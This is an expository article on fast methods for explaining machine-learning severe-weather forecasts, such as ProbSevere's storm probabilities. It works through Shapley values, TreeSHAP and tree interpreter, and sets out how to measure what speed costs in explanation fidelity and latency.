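# Fast explanations for time-critical forecasting: approximation, precomputation and templates, and the fidelity each gives up

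## Forecasting against the clock, and what it means to explain a forecast

Forecasters who warn the public of hazards increasingly consult probabilities from machine-learning models. An explanation of such a probability describes how the model arrived at it, usually by listing which inputs raised or lowered it and by how much. Computing an exact explanation can take far longer than computing the forecast. The delay hardly matters when a decision can wait a day, but a forecaster tracking a thunderstorm may have only a few minutes. Researchers have therefore developed faster methods, most of which give up part of what the slow explanation would contain. Most of the direct evidence on how forecasters use them comes from severe-weather forecasting in the United States.

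### The warning desk

The National Weather Service (NWS), the US government's forecasting agency, issues warnings through local offices. Under its *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023), forecasters should issue a severe thunderstorm warning when radar, satellite or reliable reports indicate hail at least one inch across or gusts of at least 58 miles per hour, and each warning lasts 30 to 60 minutes.

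*Storm-Based Warning Fundamentals*, a National Weather Service training course, lays out the choices a forecaster makes besides whether to warn: the type of warning, its duration, the area it covers, the hail size and wind speed to state, and a tag for the expected severity of damage. Forecasters should settle the meteorological choices before they start drawing the area, so that drawing, checking and sending the warning takes under two minutes.

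Forecasters usually have to watch several storms at once. The National Weather Service's *Warning Methodology* (2022) teaches a loop for this: screen all the storms in the area, rank them, analyze the highest-ranked one, decide, and start again. One pass should take an experienced forecaster about five minutes. If sending the warning takes up to two of those, roughly three remain for screening all the storms and analyzing the worst. When the top storm shows an unmistakable signature, such as radar echoes from debris that a tornado has lofted, and has no adequate warning in force, the forecaster skips the analysis and warns immediately. An explanation of a model's probability adds little in that case and is useful mainly for ambiguous storms, which also take longer to analyze.

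The evidence changes at different speeds during the loop. In a similar procedure, the National Weather Service's *The I-SPIDA Warning Workflow*, forecasters review the atmosphere around the storms only every few cycles but check the storms every cycle. An MIT Lincoln Laboratory analysis of radar scanning options found that frequent scans at the lowest angle mattered most for tornado warnings, even when the radar took longer to complete a full sweep of the sky as a result.

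### A probability for every storm

ProbSevere v3 condenses much of this evidence into four probabilities per storm for the next 60 minutes: severe hail, severe wind, a tornado, and at least one of the three. NOAA, the NWS's parent agency, developed the software with CIMSS, a satellite-meteorology institute at the University of Wisconsin, and it became operational in August 2025, according to CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3*. It outlines each storm and collects measurements inside the outline, including radar estimates of hail size and rotation, lightning rates, cloud-top growth seen by satellite, and properties of the surrounding air from a weather model. It then computes each probability with gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no tests.

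The probabilities refresh every two minutes, according to the file specification from NOAA (2025), so they change two or three times during one five-minute pass. In the specification's sample file, the system finished writing the probabilities 84 seconds after the moment they describe. An explanation can only start once the probability exists, so it begins late. If it took another two minutes, a newer probability would already have replaced the one it explains.

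Forecasters do not have to issue a warning within two minutes, however. In an experiment reported in *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Thiel, 2023), NWS forecasters used ProbSevere v3 on live weather in simulated warning shifts. They mentioned its probabilities as an influence on 72 of their 96 warnings, but never issued a warning on the probabilities alone. They used the tool to triage storms and to decide whether to issue, reissue or cancel a warning, or let it expire. At each refresh, then, a forecaster has the fairly narrow task of deciding whether another storm now deserves attention first and whether the new probability changes the plan for the current one.

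Forecasters also need to get used to the raw percentages, because a tornado probability that sounds low may be a serious signal. *ProbSevere* (Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff, 2022), a presentation to forecasters, put the tornado model's most skillful range at 30–40% and noted that values of 60% or more were very rare.

### What a forecaster could learn from an explanation

An explanation might have helped with one storm in the 2023 experiment. On 24 May a group of forecasters was watching a supercell, a rotating thunderstorm, over Elko County, Nevada. Rising ProbSevere values helped persuade them to keep a severe thunderstorm warning in effect. The tornado probability peaked at around 17%, but Thiel records that they held back from a tornado warning because the cloud base was high, which makes tornadoes less likely. Cintineo and colleagues list cloud-base height among the tornado model's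 inputs. The forecasters could not tell from the 17% alone whether the high cloud base had already lowered it. If it had, discounting the storm again for the same reason would have counted the same evidence twice.

An explanation could also help a forecaster spot a known weakness in the model. CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* warns that shallow storms with little lightning often receive low probabilities. A forecaster who sees that scarce lightning is lowering the probability can judge whether this is such a storm. When a probability jumps, the forecaster could see which measurement caused the change, then check that measurement on radar.

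This information usually takes the form of an attribution, a number for each input measuring how much it raised or lowered one prediction. CIMSS's *The impact of satellite inputs in ProbSevere v3* works through the case of a storm that struck Canton, Illinois, on 19 March. At 18:18 UTC the model predicted a 30% chance of any severe hazard. The five most important inputs were the rate at which temperature fell with height near the ground, the wind between one and three kilometres up, the wind shear (the change of wind with height), the lightning rate, and the growth rate of the cloud top. Damaging wind followed at about 19:00 and a tornado report at 19:30. In the live display, a forecaster can hover over a storm to read its probabilities and selected input values, but those values appear without any measure of how much each one mattered.

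The Canton list is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves on average over many cases. *Thunderstorm nowcasting with deep learning* (2022), for example, used attributions to rank whole data sources, such as radar and satellite imagery, by their importance to the model. Developers can prepare a ranking like that months ahead and put it in training material, so it uses none of the forecaster's computing time. But a forecaster at 18:18 could not have learned from it that cloud-top growth was unusually important over Canton.

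The fidelity of any explanation is how well it describes what the model did. Fidelity is easily confused with plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation sounds to an expert, and with forecast accuracy, which is whether the prediction turned out to be right.

Plausibility is weak evidence of fidelity. Most meteorologists would accept "strong shear and a low cloud base" as a good reason for a high tornado probability, whether or not the model had used either. *ProbSevere version 3* (2024) describes the model's most important predictors as consistent with earlier research on severe storms, which is reassuring about the model but does not test whether the importance scores are faithful. Fidelity is also different from forecast accuracy. Thiel describes neighbouring storms whose outlines merged into one, after which the probability jumped or stopped representing the storm of interest.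 An explanation of that jump could be faithful even though the probability was misleading.

### The Shapley value

Comparing the fidelity of two explanations is easier when both are meant to compute the same definite quantity. The most common choice is the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods together under the Shapley value and named the result SHAP.

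The idea is to start with every input hidden and reveal them one at a time. With nothing revealed, the best guess at the model's output is its average over all cases. Each revealed input moves that guess, until all are known and the guess equals the actual prediction. The size of each move depends on what came before it, so the Shapley value of an input is its average move over every possible order. Written out for input $i$ among $n$ inputs:

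$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output over cases that match the current one on the inputs in $S$. The term in brackets is the change in this average when $i$ becomes known after the inputs in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

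A toy tornado model with two inputs makes this concrete. Its output is 0.8 if shear is strong and the cloud base is low, and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of strong or weak shear and low or high cloud base are equally common. For a storm with strong shear and a low cloud base, the averages are:

| Revealed so far | Model outputs still possible | Average, $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
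| Strong shear | 0.8, 0 | 0.4 |
| Low cloud base | 0.8, 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If shear comes first, it adds 0.2 to the starting guess of 0.2, and the cloud base then adds 0.4. If the cloud base comes first, it adds 0.2 and shear then adds 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.3. The starting guess and the two attributions sum to the forecast, 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it, give a missing input zero, and never give an input less when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

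Attributions can also be negative. For a storm like the one in Nevada, with strong shear but a high cloud base, the toy model's output is 0. The same procedure gives shear +0.1 and cloud base −0.3, and 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. The forecaster would see at once that the high cloud base had already lowered the model's output. A global summary would not show this. Averaging the attributions over all four combinations, ignoring their signs, gives 0.2 for each feature, although cloud base counts three times as much as shear in this storm.

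A simpler test is to change one input and see how the forecast changes. CIMSS reports that when the developers set the cloud-top growth rate to zero for the Canton storm, the probability fell from 30% to 14%. By this test, an input that ranked only fifth accounted for about half the probability. The ranking and the test can both be right because they measure different things. Setting one input to zero shows its effect while all the others stay the same. In the toy model, switching shear from strong to weak lowers the output from 0.8 to 0, and so does raising the cloud base. If both drops were read as shares of the prediction, they would add up to 1.6, when there was only 0.8 to explain. The Shapley value divides the joint effect between the inputs that produced it.

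### Why the exact calculation is slow

With two inputs there were four averages to compute. Each input is either revealed or hidden, so $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets, and every additional input doubles the number of averages. Cintineo and colleagues list 15 inputs for the 2022 version of ProbSevere's tornado model, which gives 32,768 subsets. Their model for any severe hazard had 22 inputs, which gives 4,194,304.

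Each subset also needs its own average. Suppose that average uses 100 past storms to fill in the hidden inputs, and that one run of the model takes a millionth of a second. Explaining one probability for one storm would then take about 419 million runs of the 22-input model, or seven minutes, during which ProbSevere would have refreshed three times. Faster hardware helps only up to a point, because 40 inputs have about a trillion subsets, and a model that uses satellite images may have thousands of pixels as inputs.

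Some models don't require going through the subsets. Lundberg and Lee show that if the output is a weighted sum of independent inputs, each Shapley value is simply the weight times the input's difference from its average. The toy model is not of this kind, since the effect of shear depends on the cloud base. Forecasters want tree models and neural networks in large part because they capture interactions like this, so the shortcuts have to work for models that contain them.

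Six kinds of method can produce an explanation in seconds. Methods for decision trees use the model's branching structure to compute attributions without visiting every subset of inputs. Sampling methods run the model on a limited number of subsets or orderings of the inputs and estimate the Shapley values from the results. For neural networks, gradient methods use how steeply the output changes as each input changes. A trained explainer is a second model that, once trained, outputs attributions in a single pass. Precomputation means preparing explanations in advance and retrieving a suitable one when the forecaster asks. Templates place values from the current storm into a fixed layout or sentence that a forecaster can read quickly.

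## How to measure what a faster explanation loses

Developers usually judge a fast explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation, a slower one of the same prediction that is exact or nearly so. Developers can compute the reference overnight because they use past storms. The comparison shows how large the gap is, but whether more computing would close it depends on the kind of shortcut that caused it.

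### Four kinds of loss

Estimation error is the loss from computing the intended quantity imprecisely. A program that estimates a Shapley value from 50 random orders of the inputs, instead of all possible orders, gets a slightly inaccurate number, and a slightly different one the next time it runs.

A substituted target is a quantity used in place of the intended one because it takes less computation. CIMSS's test on the Canton storm set cloud-top growth to zero and needed only one extra run of the model. The result was exact, but it was not a Shapley value.

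Mismatch is the loss from showing an explanation made for another case, an average case or an older version of the model. For example, a forecaster at 18:22 might read attributions for the same storm at 18:18, before its rotation tightened. Omission is the loss from leaving out inputs that mattered. A display with room for three inputs would leave out a high cloud base that ranked fourth.

More computing time reliably cures only estimation error. Let $\phi_i$ be the reference attribution for input $i$, $\hat\phi_i$ the fast one, and $\tilde\phi_i$ the value the fast method would settle on if it could run forever. Then

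$$\hat\phi_i - \phi_i = (\hat\phi_i - \tilde\phi_i) + (\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i)$$

The first bracket is estimation error, which shrinks as the method runs longer. The second is the effect of substituting a different target, which running longer does not change. There is good evidence that this effect can be large. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores. They ran the sampling methods until the results stopped changing, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods still ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders on several predictions.

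Mismatch goes away only if the computer makes a new explanation for the current storm. Omission depends mostly on how much the forecaster has time to read, which a faster processor does not change.

A precise-looking error figure may cover only part of the estimation error. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes Shapley values to a tolerance the user chooses, such as one millionth. In one experiment, eight training cases supplied the values for the hidden inputs. The guarantee held for those eight cases but did not cover the error from using them to represent the whole population. That error could be much larger than one millionth.

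### Comparing attributions with a reference

Suppose a tornado model gives a storm a probability 10 percentage points above the model's average. The table shows invented attributions for that storm, in percentage points.

| Input | Reference | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Radar rotation | +12 | +9 |
| Cloud-base height | −8 | +5 |
| Wind shear | +6 | +3 |
| Lightning rate | −3 | −4 |
| Cloud-top growth | +2 | −2 |
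| Hail size | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +10 | +10 |

The fast explanation shows the cloud base raising the probability when it actually lowered it. Checking the sum wouldn't catch this error, because both columns add up to the right total. A forecaster who believed the explanation might count the high cloud base twice, which was the risk with the Nevada supercell.

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the two columns:

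$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2$$

The mean squared error here is 208/6, or about 34.7, and its square root is 5.9 percentage points. The cloud base contributes 169 of the 208, which the single figure doesn't show, since six errors of 5.9 points each would give the same result. The figure is also hard to judge without comparing it to the size of the attributions. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested KernelSHAP, a common sampling method, on text classifiers, the typical largest error was between 0.05 and 0.10, which was 10–43% of the largest attribution. In the table, the largest error (13) is bigger than the largest attribution (12).

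Subtracting one explanation from another also makes sense only if both measure the same quantity. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that values from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

Rank correlation compares the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between input $i$'s ranks in the two explanations, and there are no ties, Spearman's version is

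$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. Ranking the values in each column by size, ignoring the signs, swaps only wind shear and lightning and gives a correlation of 0.94. Ranking them from most positive to most negative gives only 0.37. A rank correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says which ranking it used. The measure also counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, although a busy forecaster will probably read only the top.

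Top-$k$ overlap considers only the inputs at the top. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ inputs with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, then

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k(\hat\phi) \cap T_k(\phi)|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts a shared input only if it also points the same way in both explanations:

$$\text{sign}_k = \frac{|\{i \in T_k(\hat\phi) \cap T_k(\phi) : \operatorname{sgn}\hat\phi_i = \operatorname{sgn}\phi_i\}|}{k}$$

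For $k=3$, the reference list is rotation, cloud base and shear, and the fast list is rotation, cloud base and lightning. They share two inputs, so the overlap is 2/3. Only rotation has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 1/3. Of the measures so far, sign agreement most clearly reveals the mistake that would mislead a forecaster.

Both scores need a comparison with chance. A random list of $k$ inputs out of $n$ shares a fraction $k/n$ with the reference on average, which is 1/2 here, so 2/3 is not much better than chance. In *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark with known correct answers, random attributions scored 0.155 for overlap and 0.078 for sign agreement on synthetic data, so an overlap of 1/2 there would be well above chance. Krishna and colleagues, by contrast, compared top-five lists for a model with seven inputs, where any two lists must share at least three. The cutoff is also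 a problem, because an input that narrowly slips from third to fourth counts as a complete miss.

A fast list can overlap perfectly with the reference and still be too short, so a better measure of omission is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that the displayed inputs account for. In the reference column, the top three inputs account for 26 of 32 points, or 81%. In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) explain predictions of mobile-network traffic and choose the length of their list to cover about 80%. A list with a high share may still omit the input the forecaster wanted to check.

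A developer can measure mismatch by computing fresh explanations for past storms and comparing each with the one the display would have shown. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, includes a rougher check, which counts how often a patient's most important input is among the three most important inputs overall. If a storm model scored low, its overall ranking of inputs would often be a poor guide to the storm on the screen. A high score would be weaker evidence that the ranking is a good guide, because the check ignores whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, and it ignores every input but the most important one in each case.

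### Testing an explanation against the model

Some measures need no reference explanation. They alter the inputs, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

The local surrogate $R^2$ treats the explanation as a simple linear formula $g$ that should imitate the model $f$ near the current case. The developer makes slightly altered copies of the case, $x^{(j)}$, and computes

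$$R^2_{\text{loc}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \bigl(f(x^{(j)}) - g(x^{(j)})\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \bigl(f(x^{(j)}) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output over the copies. A score of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means the formula does no better than quoting the average. The measure can also test for mismatch. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), each test case borrows the explanation of the most similar stored case, and the $R^2$ shows how well the borrowed formula predicts the model's output.

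The result depends on how different the copies are. A model built from decision trees has a constant output between its thresholds, so it may give very similar copies the same probability, which makes the denominator zero. If the copies differ too much, they are no longer local. The measure also needs slopes, meaning the change in output per unit change in input, so it suits some explanations better than others. Shapley values are not slopes, even for a linear model, so using them as slopes could give a perfect explanation a poor $R^2$.

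This makes comparisons between methods harder to interpret. Basaran and Dressler found that their gradient-based method beat SHAP by a median of 0.41 in local $R^2$, but their SHAP runs used only 16 samples and varied from one run to the next. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the gap is due to using so few samples and how much is due to SHAP's different target.

Deletion tests remove the top-ranked inputs and watch the prediction. If $x^{\setminus T_k}$ is the case with its top $k$ inputs replaced by neutral values, the score is the drop

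$$D_k = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus T_k})$$

A large drop suggests that the explanation identified inputs the prediction depended on. Researchers often average the drop over several values of $k$. However, removing an input that was holding the probability down makes it rise. In the invented storm, deleting the rotation and the cloud base together would cause a fall and a rise that offset each other, so a correct explanation could score badly.

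The opposite test keeps only the top inputs and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The two tests can disagree. In the toy model from the previous section, the output is 0.8 only when shear is strong and the cloud base is low. An explanation that names only shear passes the deletion test, because weakening the shear drops the output to 0. But it fails the opposite test, because keeping the shear and raising the cloud base also gives 0.

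Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can happen between any two of three common measures: deletion, keeping only the top inputs, and a squared-error test of predicted changes. They argue that this usually happens because the measures test different meanings of importance, not because the measurement is sloppy. "Shear mattered" can mean that the prediction needed strong shear or that strong shear was enough by itself. It therefore makes sense to use the test closest to the forecaster's question. If a forecaster asks whether the model has already allowed for a high cloud base, that is probably a test of the sign and size of one attribution, and a deletion score for the whole list would be of little help.

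Weather data also make it hard to choose a replacement for the values the program removes. Basaran and Dressler use zeros, but a cloud-base height of zero means cloud at ground level, not a missing value. Filling in values from other storms is often no better. If the program replaces a storm's radar reflectivity with that of a weak shower but leaves the estimated hail size at two inches, it creates a storm that cannot exist. The training data contained nothing like it, so the change in the model's output may have little to do with how the model handled the real storm.

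One remedy is to replace related inputs together. *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) did this with groups such as storm measurements and environmental conditions. This preserves relationships within each group but not between groups, and it cannot show which input in a group mattered.

For models that read satellite images, a good score can be misleading even if the altered images look reasonable. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) used the reverse of the deletion test, restoring an image's pixels in order of importance. They built explanations of image classifiers to score well on this test, and these beat every other method. When they disabled the internal features that had supported the original prediction, the explanations kept about 80% of their score, so the restored pixels were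 mostly producing the right answer through other parts of the network. Some explanations even produced the expected label from an entirely black image.

### When the reference is one choice among several

Flora and colleagues measured how much established methods disagree when ranking the inputs of weather models. They applied about ten methods to three logistic regression models, which predict tornadoes, severe hail and severe wind from an experimental storm-scale forecast system, and to a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that predicts freezing roads. On average, two methods shared 6 of their top 10 inputs but agreed on the rank of only 2 or 3, even though the study counted ranks that differed by one as agreement.

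For the tornado model, two methods ranked the north–south wind near the ground first, another ranked the length of the storm's track first, and the rest ranked rotation in the lowest two kilometres first. Flora and colleagues judged all the rankings physically plausible, so a forecaster could not have picked out the best one by eye.

Some disagreement is natural. Flora and colleagues compare it to forecast verification, where different scores measure different aspects of a forecast's quality. But they also found that correlated inputs were a major cause. Updraft speed and radar reflectivity, for example, both carry information about a storm's intensity. If a method scrambles one, the other still supplies much of the same information, so the method can rank both too low.

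When inputs are correlated, there is more than one exact Shapley value to use as a reference. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 when rotation is strong and 0 otherwise, and receives the lightning rate but never uses it. Half of past storms had strong rotation, and exactly those storms had frequent lightning. The storm to be explained has both.

The previous section averaged the model's output over past storms that match whatever has been revealed so far. Mohammadi and colleagues call this the conditional definition. Under this definition, frequent lightning alone raises the average from 0.4 to 0.8 because frequent lightning implies strong rotation. Each input gets an attribution of 0.2. The interventional definition instead fills in hidden inputs from all past storms, regardless of what has been revealed. It gives lightning 0 and rotation 0.4. Both answers are exact. The interventional definition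 is better for finding out which inputs the model used, but it requires running the model on storms with frequent lightning and weak rotation, which never occurred. If a developer scored a fast interventional method against a conditional reference, a flawless computation would appear wrong by 0.2 on each input.

A fidelity score therefore needs to come with its reference, including how the developer defined a hidden input and which past cases supplied the replacement values. Computing a second defensible reference also helps. If the two references differ more from each other than the fast explanation differs from either, making the fast explanation more precise will probably not help the forecaster much. If the fast explanation is well outside the range between them, the faster method has lost meaningful fidelity.

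The figure of 6 in 10 should not be used as a pass mark, however, because it compares global rankings by methods with different aims. A fast method that tries to reproduce one specific quantity should match that quantity much more closely. Some overlap is also expected by chance, since the road model had 30 inputs and two random top-ten lists would share about three.

Another response is to show the disagreement. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) display the results of three attribution methods side by side for the same random forest and treat contradictions as places to investigate. One of the forests they use was trained on meteorological data. This approach suits model development or a review after the event. A forecaster with three minutes for all the storms in the area has no time to decide between methods, so the developers have to choose one beforehand.

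### Reading a claim about speed

A forecaster cares about latency, the time between asking for one explanation and seeing it. Published speeds are often throughput, the number of explanations per second. If a computer explains a batch of 1,000 storms in 10 seconds, its throughput is 100 per second, but a forecaster may wait all 10 seconds for one storm. In tests of a retrieval service in *Vortex* (2025), larger batches raised throughput but lengthened the wait for each query.

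The difference can change which hardware is the better choice. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) is a program that computes Shapley values for tree models on graphics processors. Eight graphics processors together explained 1.2 million cases per second, an average of less than a microsecond each. With 10,000 cases, one graphics processor was 13 to 19 times faster than 40 ordinary processor cores on medium and large models. But for one medium-sized model, the ordinary cores were faster when there were fewer than about 180 cases. A local office following 30 storms is well below that number, but a central system explaining every storm in the country might not be.

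An explanation method's speed on one model also does not predict its speed on another. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, applied TreeSHAP, a standard algorithm for explaining tree models, to two network-attack detectors. Explaining 5,000 cases took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for a gradient-boosted model. That averages 140 and 0.3 milliseconds per case, but a single request may take longer than these large-batch averages.

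Many timings leave out part of the wait. The first request after a program starts is usually slow, because the program must load the model and reserve memory, and benchmarks often discard it as warm-up. GPUTreeShap also has a preparation step that takes up to 1.6 seconds per model. These delays matter little for a service that runs all day, unless it has to restart during an outbreak.

Other stages recur with every request. Basaran and Dressler add up the time for the prediction, the explanation and the communication between components. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) explain alarms in data centres. Their timer leaves out the prediction and the grouping of results for display, and they state that it does not measure the full delay from sensor to screen. They cut the average measured time from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds per decision, mainly by showing an older explanation,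 labelled as such, whenever little had changed. This reuse introduces some mismatch between the explanation shown and the current decision, and a fresh explanation still takes as long as it did before.

Methods may also be timed under different conditions. Mohammadi and colleagues report 0.2 to 0.7 seconds per text for their method and 3 to 20 seconds for KernelSHAP, but they ran their method on a GPU and KernelSHAP on a CPU. Basaran and Dressler timed SHAP offline and their own method in the live system.

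Averages also hide slow requests. *RISED* defines latency as the mean over repeated calls. If 19 requests take half a second and the twentieth takes 30 seconds, the mean is about two seconds, although none of the requests took close to that time. A warning desk would learn more from the time within which 95% or 99% of explanations arrive. Developers should measure this on a recorded outbreak, with many storms on the screen and several forecasters asking at once, because requests are most likely to queue then.

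## Fast explanations for decision-tree models

Decision trees are among the easiest models to explain quickly, because a computer can retrace the simple tests that lead from the inputs to the forecast. In a tree that forecasts tornadoes, each storm starts at the top node, or root, which compares one input with a threshold, for example whether wind shear exceeds 20 metres per second. The result determines which of two lower nodes the storm goes to next, and the tests continue until it reaches a leaf, a node with no further test. The forecast probability is the share of training storms at that leaf that produced a tornado, so if 30 out of 100 did, a new storm that reaches it gets a probability of 30%.

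A random forest averages the probabilities from many trees. To keep the trees different, training builds each one from a random subset of the past cases and chooses each test from a random subset of the inputs (Loken, Clark and McGovern, 2022, *Comparing and Interpreting Differently Designed Random Forests*).

### Tree interpreter

The nodes above the leaves have tornado fractions too, each covering all the training storms that passed through. Tree interpreter, a Python package by Ando Saabas, turns these fractions into attributions. It follows the storm down a tree, notes how the fraction changes at each step, and credits the change to the input that the node tested. An input that comes up several times on the path collects the sum of its changes. The program then averages over all the trees:

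$$F(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\text{contrib}_j(x,k)\right)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forest's probability for storm $x$, $J$ is the number of trees, $K$ is the number of inputs, $c_j$ is the fraction at the root of tree $j$, and $\text{contrib}_j(x,k)$ is the total change credited to input $k$ in that tree. The first term, the bias, is the event's frequency in the training data. The contributions account for the rest of the forecast.

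This takes about as much work as making the forecast. A path of 20 tests in each of 500 trees requires 10,000 subtractions, and the program never has to run the model on altered inputs.

Tree interpreter's shortcut makes its attributions depend on the order in which the tree tests its inputs. The toy tornado model outputs 0.8 only when shear is strong and the cloud base is low. If its tree tests shear first, the average output along the path of a storm that meets both conditions rises from 0.2 to 0.4 after the shear test, then to 0.8 after the cloud-base test. Tree interpreter therefore attributes 0.2 to shear and 0.4 to cloud base, although the two matter equally and have Shapley values of 0.3 each. A tree that tested cloud base first would make the same forecasts but swap the two attributions.

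| Storm and input | Shear tested first | Cloud base tested first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shear, low cloud base: shear | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Strong shear, low cloud base: cloud base | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Strong shear, high cloud base: shear | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Strong shear, high cloud base: cloud base | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The second storm resembles the one over Nevada. Whichever test comes first, a forecaster would learn that the high cloud base had lowered the probability, but the size of the effect would vary by a factor of two. Shear gets no credit in the second column because a high cloud base determines the output before the tree tests shear.

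In this example, the Shapley value is the average of the credits from the two orders. A forest contains trees with different orders, which brings tree interpreter closer to the Shapley value. But the orders are not equally common, because training tends to put the most informative tests near the top. As Loken and colleagues note, tree interpreter tends to give more credit to inputs that appear deeper in the trees.

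The order of the splits can even make a feature's attribution fall when the feature matters more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, demonstrated this with a disease-risk model that has the same structure as the toy tornado model. Suppose the tornado model's developers change it so that a low cloud base adds 0.1 to the output whatever the shear. The cloud base now matters more, so training splits on it first. Tree interpreter's attribution for it falls from 0.4 to 0.25, while its Shapley value rises from 0.30 to 0.35. A forecaster comparing tree interpreter's explanations before and after the update would conclude that the model had come to rely less on the cloud base.

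Tree interpreter loses fidelity because it computes a different quantity from the intended one. It computes that quantity exactly, gives the same answer every time, and always adds up to the forecast, so repeating the calculation or checking the sum doesn't expose the problem. Readers may also expect a different division of credit. When Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the original disease model and asked them to divide the increase in risk between its two symptoms, the most common answer was an equal split. Few gave more to the symptom tested second, as tree interpreter does.

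Besides being fast, tree interpreter never has to evaluate an impossible storm, because it uses only the storm's actual values. Loken and colleagues describe a slower option in the package that credits each change to the combination of inputs tested so far. In the toy model, this would give 0.2 to shear alone and 0.4 to shear and cloud base together, which better describes how the model works. The option was so slow with their forests that they ran it only on cases with a storm report. For a forest with many trees, the plain version may be less misleading than it is in the toy model, since Flora and colleagues found it comparable to SHAP for estimating the effects of inputs.

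### TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues also introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for trees without going through every subset of inputs.

For a single subset $S$ of the inputs, the program checks at each node whether the tested input is in $S$. If it is, the program follows the branch that matches the storm's value. If not, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training storms that took it. The weighted average of the leaves it reaches is $v(S)$, the model's average output given the inputs in $S$. Repeating this for all subsets takes time proportional to $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $M$ the number of inputs.

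TreeSHAP saves time by treating each leaf separately. Only the inputs on the path to a leaf affect whether a storm reaches it, and each supplies one factor in the leaf's contribution. In the toy model, the only leaf that matters has a value of 0.8, and half the training storms passed each test on the way to it. With both inputs hidden, the leaf contributes 0.8 × ½ × ½ = 0.2. Revealing strong shear replaces one ½ with 1 and gives 0.4. If the storm had weak shear, revealing it would change that factor to 0.

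Subsets that differ only in inputs off the path produce the same result, so the program doesn't need to distinguish them. For inputs on the path, it tracks only the share of subsets of each size that reaches the leaf, which is enough because the Shapley formula gives equal weight to subsets of the same size. The running time becomes proportional to $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the trees. For a model with 22 inputs and trees six levels deep, a factor of 4,194,304 in the running time shrinks to 36. Lundberg and colleagues reported a time of 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 inputs.

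Boosted models such as ProbSevere usually add up log-odds and convert only the total into a probability, so standard TreeSHAP attributions are in log-odds. An attribution of +1 would raise a probability from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%. A display that labelled such numbers as percentage points would be wrong.

### Two ways to hide an input

The procedure above is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. It fills in hidden inputs from the training counts stored in the tree, so it is fast and needs no other data. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) describes it as a convenient approximation of the conditional definition, which averages over past storms that match the revealed inputs.

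The approximation depends on how the tree is built. The earlier example model outputs 0.8 for strong rotation and ignores lightning. Suppose strong rotation and frequent lightning almost always occur together, in half of past storms. For a tree that tests only rotation, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives rotation 0.4 and lightning 0. Another tree could test lightning first and then rotation in both branches, and still give the same output for every possible storm. Its attributions would be about 0.2 each, because nearly all training storms in the frequent-lightning branch also had strong rotation. So two models with identical outputs can get different explanations, a weakness that *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) also acknowledges.

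The interventional version gives 0.4 and 0 for both trees because it depends only on the model's outputs, not on how the tree is built. It fills in hidden inputs with values from a background set of real cases, which can produce combinations that no real storm could have. This is partly why Li and colleagues chose the path-dependent version.

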